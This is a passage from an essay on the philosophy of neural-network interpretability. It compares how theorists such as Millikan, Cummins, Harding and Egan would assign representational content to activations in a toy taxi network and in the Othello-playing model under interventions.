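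Chalmers's requirement that separate parts of a state occupy separate regions would rule out these translations. In a network, it would mean giving each variable its own neurons. But many researchers think that networks spread information across neurons, and this restriction generally gave the lowest scores in Sutter and colleagues' experiments with a simpler task. Allowing only linear translations is less strict, but some evidence suggests that networks also store information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues say the linear results seem more informative to them, but they cannot formally justify this impression.

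A pragmatic account can give part of an answer. Because the later layers' weights are fixed, those layers respond to the activations in one definite way, whichever description a researcher prefers. The taxi network doubles x₁, and describing the layer as (u, v) does not make it count passengers. In a large network, however, researchers cannot tell from the weights alone which properties those responses track. They need a simpler description, and choosing one raises the same dilemma.

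The Othello results hold up fairly well against this criticism. Nanda and colleagues made the network predict moves for a different board by adding a vector to its activations, an operation too simple to do much of the network's computation for it. Li and colleagues' interventions also succeeded on boards unlike any in the training games.

### What each position says about the same activation

Suppose square E6 holds an opponent's disc, and a researcher adds the vector that changes "yours" to "mine" for that square. The table shows what each philosophical position implies about the altered state and about x₂ in the taxi network.

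| Position | x₂ in the taxi network | The altered state for E6 |
|---|---|---|
| Present access makes content | Represents passengers for the researcher only | Represents nothing about this game for the later layers, unless the access such states usually give is what counts |
| Harding | Fails the condition of use | Represents the disc as "mine", falsely |
| Millikan | Represents nothing if no later layer has ever used it | Represents the disc as "mine", falsely, if training kept such states because they matched the game |
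| Cummins | Represents passengers if its values mirror their number | Belongs to a structure that fits a different board, so it is an error when the target is this one |
| Egan | Has no cognitive content, because the network does not use it to estimate fares | May be described as "mine" or by colour, depending on what the researcher wants to explain |

Cummins stands apart on x₂, which, like the unused strengths of the rat's connections, is an example of the unexploited content he believes in.

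Millikan's condition is easier to check for the Othello network than for a rat, because researchers know exactly what the network's training rewarded and can repeat the training, examining the network at every stage. Chatbots have a more complicated history because they go through more than one stage of training. Harding points out that models also adapt to the examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and she thinks it is unclear whether this is the kind of learning that could give a state its function.
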